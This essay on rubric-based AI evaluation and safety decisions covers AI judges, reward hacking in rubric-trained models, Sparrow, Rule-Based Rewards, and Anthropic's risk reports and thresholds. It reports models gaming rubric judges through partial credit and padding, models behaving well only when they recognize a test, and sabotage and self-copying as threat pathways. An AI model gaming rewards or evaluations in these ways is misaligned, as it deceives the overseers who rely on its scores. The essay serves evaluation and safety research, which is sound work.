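People may not be able to settle their criteria before seeing any answers, although we have assumed so far that they can. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues describe EvalGen, a tool they built in which a language model suggests criteria and the user marks sample outputs as good or bad. The tool then looks for automated checks that agree with the user's marks. The nine industry practitioners who tried it needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs a user had seen.

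A study of nine people using one tool can't establish how common this is, or whether the revised criteria are better. RubricBench shows that criteria written in advance can still work well. Its annotators never saw the answers, because someone who already likes one answer may write criteria to fit it.

Later work suggests that criteria need testing on real answers. In an experiment with 750 RubricBench pairs, *From Structure to Validity* first asked a model to write criteria that would separate good answers from bad ones. This raised accuracy only from 48.1% to 48.4%. Selecting criteria by how they performed on six sample answers raised it to 49.0%, but 18% of the selected criteria did not fit the task. Filtering out unsuitable criteria before selection raised it to 49.9%. These gains are small enough to be due to chance, and even the best result was no better than guessing. The unsuitable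 criteria are more informative, because they show that a criterion can separate answers well while measuring the wrong thing.

An evaluator can allow for drift without changing the rules from one answer to the next. The simplest way is to draft the criteria, grade a sample, revise the criteria, and then keep them fixed while grading everything, including the sample again. The sample should preferably not come from the systems under comparison. Otherwise the evaluator might, even unintentionally, settle on criteria that favour one of them.

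### Clearer to the judges, but no closer to people

Disagreement among AI judges might show which criteria need revising, and finding it requires no human ratings. Han and Kim (2026) tested this idea in *Agreement Without Alignment*. A model split existing rubrics into 75 smaller criteria, and five AI judges from three companies applied them to sample items. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the 23 criteria that had caused the most disagreement within their rubrics, using the judges' explanations and, where possible, examples. As a control, it rewrote 23 other criteria in the same way.

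Han and Kim chose their hypotheses and tests before running the evaluation, which took almost 130,000 requests. The table compares the revised rubrics with the originals.

| Material | Human ratings | Change in agreement among judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 news summaries | Three experts | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| 1,000 medical items from HealthBench | Physicians' majority | −0.012 | −0.023 |
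| 360 chat replies | Three annotators | +0.027 | +0.005 |

Agreement among judges is measured with Krippendorff's alpha in every row, but the measure of agreement with people differs from row to row. Only the increase of 0.069 was significant after correcting for the number of tests. Rewriting the control criteria produced almost none of that increase, so it depended on rewriting the disputed criteria. But agreement with the experts did not improve (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021).

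This probably happened because the rewriting model picked one interpretation of each unclear criterion and the judges adopted it. Nobody had checked whether the experts interpreted the criteria the same way. On all three datasets, the judges agreed with people slightly less after the disputed criteria were rewritten than after the control criteria were, though these differences could be due to chance.

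The summaries result is weaker evidence of a shared mistake than it may appear, because averaging five judges already removes most of their independent errors. Even if the extra agreement had been entirely genuine, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that the average's agreement with experts would have risen by only about 0.01, too little for this study to detect. Still, the study gives developers another reason not to treat agreement among judges as a substitute for human ratings.

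### When AI judges prefer AI writing

AI judges can also agree on a preference that experts would reject. Li and colleagues at Meta removed a section from each of a set of well-written computer science papers and had a model write a replacement of similar length. They used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 as both writers and judges, and showed the judges each pair in both orders. The judges preferred the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When GPT-5.6 generated a rubric for each section, the AI version scored higher every time.

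Those rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that the section should mention. They rewarded an introduction that summarized the whole paper and penalized the human author for leaving details out on purpose. The medical checklists similarly reward a student for asking every question.

Meta calls its remedy expert-aligned rubrics. It assumes that the expert's section is better than the model's, and has an AI system repeatedly revise the instructions for writing rubrics to find a version that scores the human sections higher. On sections from five held-out papers, the model's sections led by an average of 4.2 points before the revision, and the human sections led by 2.8 after it. The new rubrics rewarded sections for being selective and concise and for keeping to their purpose.

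The assumption is also the method's main weakness. If a model's section were better, the procedure would still search for criteria that favor the human one, and it might just learn to recognize human style. Li and colleagues told the system to avoid "superficial tells". They also found that the human advantage over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for papers with high writing quality but only 0.37 for those with low writing quality. This suggests the rubrics measure more than authorship, although the experiment can't rule out that authorship plays a part.

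Meta then used the rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B. The model's score was the lowest it received on three sets of rubrics, with 10 as the human level. It rose from 8.1 to 9.6 on paper sections and from 2.8 to 8.2 on stories, but only from 2.7 to 4.0 on Wikipedia articles.

The evidence from human judges is much more limited. In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times to 2 on sections of their own papers and 19 times to 1 on stories. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) pointed out when Meta announced the work in September that this is only 38 judgments. Such lopsided results are unlikely to be luck, but the judges had developed the method themselves. They also compared the trained model only with its untrained version, so their judgments don't show that it writes as well as an expert.

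### What training does to a rubric

A rubric that works for grading finished answers may stop working when it is used to train a model, because training can raise the model's score even if it makes the answers worse in ways the rubric omits.

Suppose an extra sentence has a probability p of meeting another criterion, worth w points. It has a probability q of containing an error, which the judge catches with probability d and penalizes by v points. Adding the sentence raises the expected score if:

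p·w > q·d·v

If no criterion covers errors, v is 0, and adding any sentence that might meet a criterion raises the expected score. A sentence with a 10% chance of meeting a 5-point criterion (p = 0.1, w = 5) gains half a point on average. Suppose one in five such sentences contains an error and the judge catches half of those errors. A 5-point penalty for each caught error would cancel the average gain, so the penalty would have to be larger to discourage padding.

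In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how this happens in practice. They trained small models on medical and science questions, using one AI judge for the reward. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the answers but had no influence on training.

Some of the apparent improvement came from fooling the judge. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the judge had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%.

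In 36% of the false credits, the answer met only part of a criterion. In another 35%, the judge assumed something that the answer had not said, and in the rest it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The first kind should be the easiest to reduce, because a criterion such as "names the drug and its dose" can be split in two.

A better judge did not solve the second problem, which lay in the rubric itself. After training with the stronger judge, the panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical questions when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers on scales from 1 to 7, and only one quality improved:

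| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% depended on avoiding faults or being correct. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this imbalance may not be the only cause. They also trained each version only once and used AI models instead of people for the overall verdicts. But Goel and colleagues note that AI judges usually favour longer answers, so the panel's preference for the untrained version's shorter answers is more convincing than a preference for the longer ones would have been.

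Meta's writing experiments had similar side effects. After the first round of training on paper sections, the model's score on the first set of rubrics rose from 8.1 to 11.0, above the human level of 10. Its score on a second set, which it had not trained on, fell from 10.4 to 7.0. In stories, the average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, while the human authors averaged 17. The trained model still scored 8.2 out of 10 on the rubric.

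Job applicants can game an interview in much the same way. If they know that the interviewer gives full marks for calming an angry client and solving the problem, they can rehearse a story in which they did both, whether or not they are good with clients. Coaching may also help a capable applicant remember a relevant example, so a higher score isn't always misleading. But an applicant has a handful of interviews and rarely sees the marks, whereas a model in training makes thousands of attempts and gets a score for each one. Criteria that work in interviews despite some coaching may therefore fail as a training reward.

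### Defenses against gaming

A stronger judge is the most obvious defense. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B gave about one seventh as many false credits as GPT-4o-mini, but it costs much more to run. Developers can also stop training before gaming starts to reduce real performance. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. Developers could not have used the training score to choose when to stop, because it kept rising.

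Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers when given the rubric, then measure how much less probability it assigns to the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric's requirements. When it stops shrinking, the model has probably stopped making real progress. In all four main training runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest rubric score. However, the warning can't detect harm to qualities that the rubric leaves out, because the panel's score omits them too.

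Length limits directly address one common form of gaming. In early experiments, Goel and colleagues found that training made research plans much longer, so they penalized any plan above a fixed length but did not limit the model's reasoning beforehand. Experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of research goals. Meta similarly targeted sentence length and other measurable features of style by adding a reward that a program calculates from the text. The average sentence fell from 27 words to 20, and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

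Other defenses change the rubric:

- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model never trains on quite the same rubric twice.
- *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training starts.
- *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights criteria during training in response to the model's mistakes, while keeping the original requirements.

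Leaving out criteria at random should make it harder to exploit any one of them, but it can't protect a quality that none of them mentions. Revising the rubric during training can protect it, if someone or something detects the new fault. Meta's second round of training did this by adding rubrics for the weaknesses that remained after the first round, and the score that had dropped to 7.0 returned to 10.4.

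An AI system that revises the criteria may still overlook the same faults as the AI judge. Developers should therefore have experts regularly compare answers from before and after training without showing them the rubric. If the experts prefer the older answers while the rubric score is rising, their reasons can become new criteria.

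## Can decisions about AI safety be divided this way?

AI companies already divide the job of judging a model's behaviour. People write rules, people or models check the behaviour against each rule separately, and a formula combines the results. Deciding whether a model is safe enough to train further or release is harder to divide, because there are almost no past outcomes to test a formula against.

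### Sparrow: one rule at a time

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow partly on human judgments about separate rules. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes 23 short rules, such as not offering financial advice. Paid raters received one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, then judged whether they had succeeded. In a separate task, they picked the best of several replies. DeepMind trained two models to predict these judgments, and a formula added the predicted preference to the average score on the rules.

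Raters agreed more when they checked conversations against specific rules about harm than when they applied one general rule against harmful statements. On the same conversations, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 for whether the chatbot had broken any of the specific rules and 0.37 for the general rule. Some of this gain may come from telling raters what counts as harm. A model that checked each rule also detected violations better than a model trained to give a single verdict. Given one conversation with a violation and one without, it would rate the one with the violation as riskier 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the single-verdict model.

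The general rule was still useful. In at least 19 of 566 conversations that targeted it, people found harms that none of the specific rules covered. Rules applied to one conversation at a time also can't detect a bias that appears only across many. One of Sparrow's rules banned stereotypes, but training made Sparrow's answers more stereotyped on two of three tests.

Averaging over 23 rules also makes each one count for little. Suppose a reply scores 0.99 on 22 rules and 0.01 on the other, which it clearly breaks. Its average is still 0.95. When choosing among finished replies, Sparrow used the geometric mean instead:

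rule score = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r₂₃)^(1/23)

This gives 0.81, a larger penalty but still not a veto.

### Rule-Based Rewards: a fitted formula

OpenAI later had a model do the ratings too. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, began with a written policy on which requests a chatbot should refuse and how. They turned it into yes-or-no propositions, such as whether a reply apologizes or criticizes the user. An AI judge estimated the probability that each was true, and a formula combined the estimates:

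total reward = R + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Here R is an ordinary reward for helpfulness, φ is the probability of a proposition or a combination of propositions, and w is its weight. A program chose the weights so that ranking sample replies by their total score gave the order the policy required. For a dangerous request, a brief, polite refusal had to score higher than a judgmental one, and both had to score higher than compliance. The weights were therefore based on the policy rather than on any record of harm.

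The researchers compared this method with training on human safety ratings and with training for helpfulness alone. They then judged the replies themselves, without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | Replies without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
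| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The combined score is 2ab / (a + b), where a and b are the two percentages, and it treats both kinds of mistake alike. In a weighted average, the model trained on human ratings would score higher if avoiding disallowed content counted more than about 4.5 times as much as answering safe requests. On unsafe requests from real users, an automated check found disallowed content in 4.0% of replies from the model trained with rules and 0.2% from the model trained on human ratings. Which method was better therefore depends on the weights, which no formula can determine.

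The human ratings also contained too few examples of bad refusals at first, and the resulting model refused every safe request in the test. Mu and colleagues added data to fix this, but the final comparison may still partly reflect how they collected the ratings. The quality of the AI judge mattered too. The largest one they tried judged about 94% of the propositions correctly, and the smallest about 44%.

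### Separate pathways to harm

Current safety assessments also divide up the ways a model could cause serious damage. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, split the risk of sabotage into at least eight numbered pathways in its February 2026 risk report. Two of these are sabotaging research at other AI developers and sabotaging decisions within major governments.

A weighted average would be the wrong way to combine such risks, because one pathway is enough for a disaster. If the pathways are independent, the right formula is:

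total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₈)

Eight pathways with a 1% risk each combine to give a total risk of 7.7%. If one pathway has a 10% risk and the others have none, the total is 10%, although the average is 1.25%. So even if a report rates the risk from every pathway "very low", the total still has to be calculated.

### Thresholds, safety cases and expert judgment

Anthropic has turned such assessments into decisions in several ways. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy relied on preset thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, that version defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required, and Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. People still had to judge whether a model had reached a level, but the policy specified what Anthropic then had to do.

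Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments and that the *Wall Street Journal* blamed competitive pressure. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

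A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's risk reports are similar. In one of the earliest, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible", according to *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A written argument can include considerations that people did not anticipate when setting thresholds, but there is no fixed standard for how much evidence is enough.

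Much of the conclusion may then rest on overall expert judgment. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", though with less conviction, after its best task-based tests stopped being informative because models scored too close to the maximum. Experts can reasonably turn to other evidence then, but without a stated rule, outsiders can't tell what evidence would have changed the rating.

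| Method | What people do | How the parts become a decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset threshold | Choose a measure, a level and a response | A rule fixed in advance | The measure can go out of date |
| Safety case | Collect evidence and argue from it | An argument that others can check | No fixed standard of sufficient evidence |
| Expert judgment | Weigh everything they know | In the experts' heads | Hard to check or repeat |
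| Risk model | Estimate separate quantities | A calculation | Sensitive to poor estimates and missing scenarios |

### Has AI doubled the pace of AI progress?

A decision from November 2026 combined several of these methods. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up the development of more capable AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that one way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much as two did before. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

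On November 10, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, and that relying on expectations makes sense because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research that caused it has happened.

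METR had examined the same question with access to Anthropic's internal data. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR concluded on November 5 that Anthropic was improving its models on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. The result might not extend to messier work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate draws on an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

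Outsiders can't fully check that conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Well-informed people also disagreed about when Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Its August report put the acceleration below a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Zinner adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward "not crossed". Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the redacted material,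 concluded from METR's public report in November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

### What a formula could have added

A formula could not have replaced the missing evidence, but it could have separated the estimate of progress from the decision to act. Suppose F is the cost of taking precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, M is the cost of failing to take them when they are needed, and p is the probability that progress has doubled. Taking precautions has the lower expected cost if:

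p > F / (F + M)

If missing a doubling is four times as bad as a false alarm, Anthropic should act once the probability of a doubling exceeds 20%. Treating METR's interval for benchmark progress as a rough probability distribution around 1.9 gives about a 40% chance that the true figure is at least 2. Under this rule, the difference between a best estimate of 1.97 and one of 2.03 would hardly have mattered.

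A formula would also have required Anthropic to choose its method of measurement in advance. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's benchmark estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analysis choices, a wider range than the confidence interval. The estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A company that makes these choices after seeing the results can end up on whichever side of the threshold it prefers. Anthropic also clarified its definition of the threshold in April 2026, after readers pointed out that it could be clearer.

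Expectations can be made checkable too. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. If Anthropic recorded a number and a date for each forecast, reviewers could later check how accurate the forecasts were, much as Meehl wanted to check clinicians' claims that a case was different.

### Combining experts' estimates by calculation

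Some researchers go further and build the whole risk estimate from separate expert judgments. The non-profit SaferAI has developed this approach for AI. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) proposes breaking the path from a model's capabilities to real harm into measurable steps. Because AI has few historical precedents, early versions must rely heavily on experts' estimates, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for some power plant risks. Later versions could rely more on data.

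*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (SaferAI, 2025) first estimates the risk from cyberattacks without AI, then estimates how each part of that risk changes with a model's results on cybersecurity benchmarks. It combines the estimates using a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which, and draws many random values to show the uncertainty in the total. It also compares estimates from people with those from language models.

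The following invented example shows the basic calculation.

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted attacks per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of breaking in | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Chance of then reaching critical systems | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Chance of then causing damage | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss per successful attack | $10 million | $10 million |
| **Expected loss per year** | **$6 million** | **$24 million** |

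Multiplying each column gives the last row. AI quadruples the expected loss, and a factor of two comes from moving through the network after breaking in, so a company could test that ability first. An expert who only called the risk "moderate" would not have helped the company decide what to test.

But the multiplication is correct only if each probability applies to attackers who completed the earlier steps. Suppose the experts instead gave averages for all attackers. Half the attackers might be skilled, with chances of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, while the rest have chances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The averages are still 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, but the chance of completing all three steps is now 0.197 instead of 0.08:

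0.5 × (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.197

The expected loss rises from $24 million to $59 million. If nobody knows how the steps are related, these averages allow any expected loss from zero to $120 million. (The chance of completing every step can't exceed the smallest of the three averages, 0.4.) A Bayesian network can represent dependence between the steps, but only if someone recognizes it and estimates its size.

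Cotra's estimate of how much AI speeds up researchers depends just as heavily on one assumption. She reasons that if AI makes algorithms improve two to three times as fast, and labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, then AI must multiply researchers' effective labour by four to nine. The general formula is:

labour multiplier = (research multiplier)^(1/α)

Here α is labour's share in producing research progress, and equal importance means α = 0.5. With α = 0.7, the range falls to 2.7–4.8.

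Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in code per engineer and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) made a different calculation and estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the code was as good as before. Others at METR disagreed. Explicit calculations didn't settle either question, but they let critics identify the assumption they reject.

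### Where safety differs from hiring

An employer can eventually compare its scores with workers' performance, but a company can't compare its safety scores with catastrophes that have never happened. If n releases have caused no catastrophe, the highest risk per release that is still compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is:

highest compatible risk = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 50 releases without a catastrophe, the upper limit on the estimated risk per release is still about 6%. Newer models differ from earlier ones, so even this limit may not apply to the next release. We also can't tell from such a record which criteria deserve the most weight.

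Equal weights help less here than in hiring, where an employer needs to rank applicants and imperfect weights barely change the ranking. A developer needs to know whether a model's risk is below an acceptable level. Even if a score ranked every model correctly by risk, the developer could still set the cutoff between safe and unsafe in the wrong place.

The model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, unlike an applicant's biographical questionnaire or a patient's biopsy. An automated summary by PulseAugur lists this among the concerns in METR's review of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It is a particular problem for a formula that assumes tests are independent. Suppose each of three tests misses 10% of dangerous models. If their errors are independent, only 0.1% of dangerous models pass all three. But if 5% of dangerous models recognize every test and behave well on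 it, at least 5% will pass all three, even though each test still misses only 10%. Adding more tests of the same kind would not bring that share below 5%.

Finally, good results on other criteria can't make up for some failures, such as a model copying itself outside the company's control. A formula for release decisions would have to let any such failure block release, and people would still have to look for dangers that nobody had listed.

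These differences rule out a fitted weighted sum as the sole basis for releasing a model. They are weaker objections to estimating separate quantities and combining them by calculation, because an expert's overall judgment has the same problems. Experts also have no record of catastrophes to learn from, and a model that produces misleading test results will also mislead experts who rely on them.

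### Why use formal rules anyway?

Two models with the same evidence would get the same decision under a written rule, even if different people assessed them in different months. The experiments on overrides suggest that people often make exceptions without good reason, though the decisions in those studies came with far more feedback than a release decision does.

Formal methods are also easier to audit. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticized a staff survey for, among other things, its sample size, broad questions and framing. Reviewers could make these criticisms because Anthropic had written down its argument. If Anthropic had also given separate estimates and a formula for combining them, the reviewers could have calculated how much the conclusion depended on the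 survey.

The audit is limited if the inputs are secret. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the same report relied substantially on non-public evidence, only some of which METR had seen. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has provisions on choosing outside reviewers and on their access. A formula can show reviewers which data they most need to see, though it can't make private data public.

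Commercial pressure gives companies another reason to choose their rules early. A company that is about to launch a profitable model has an incentive to interpret ambiguous results favourably. If it has already fixed a threshold, it must either follow it or visibly change it. Anthropic's critics could object to the February 2026 rewrite because the earlier commitments were in writing, but the rewrite still went ahead. A rule that a company can change by itself therefore offers only partial protection.

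In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this wait hopelessly short. Amodei has proposed a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A law would apply to competitors too, so waiting would not put any single company at a disadvantage. An auditor could easily verify either waiting period, but someone still has to judge how many days are enough to find a dangerous fault.
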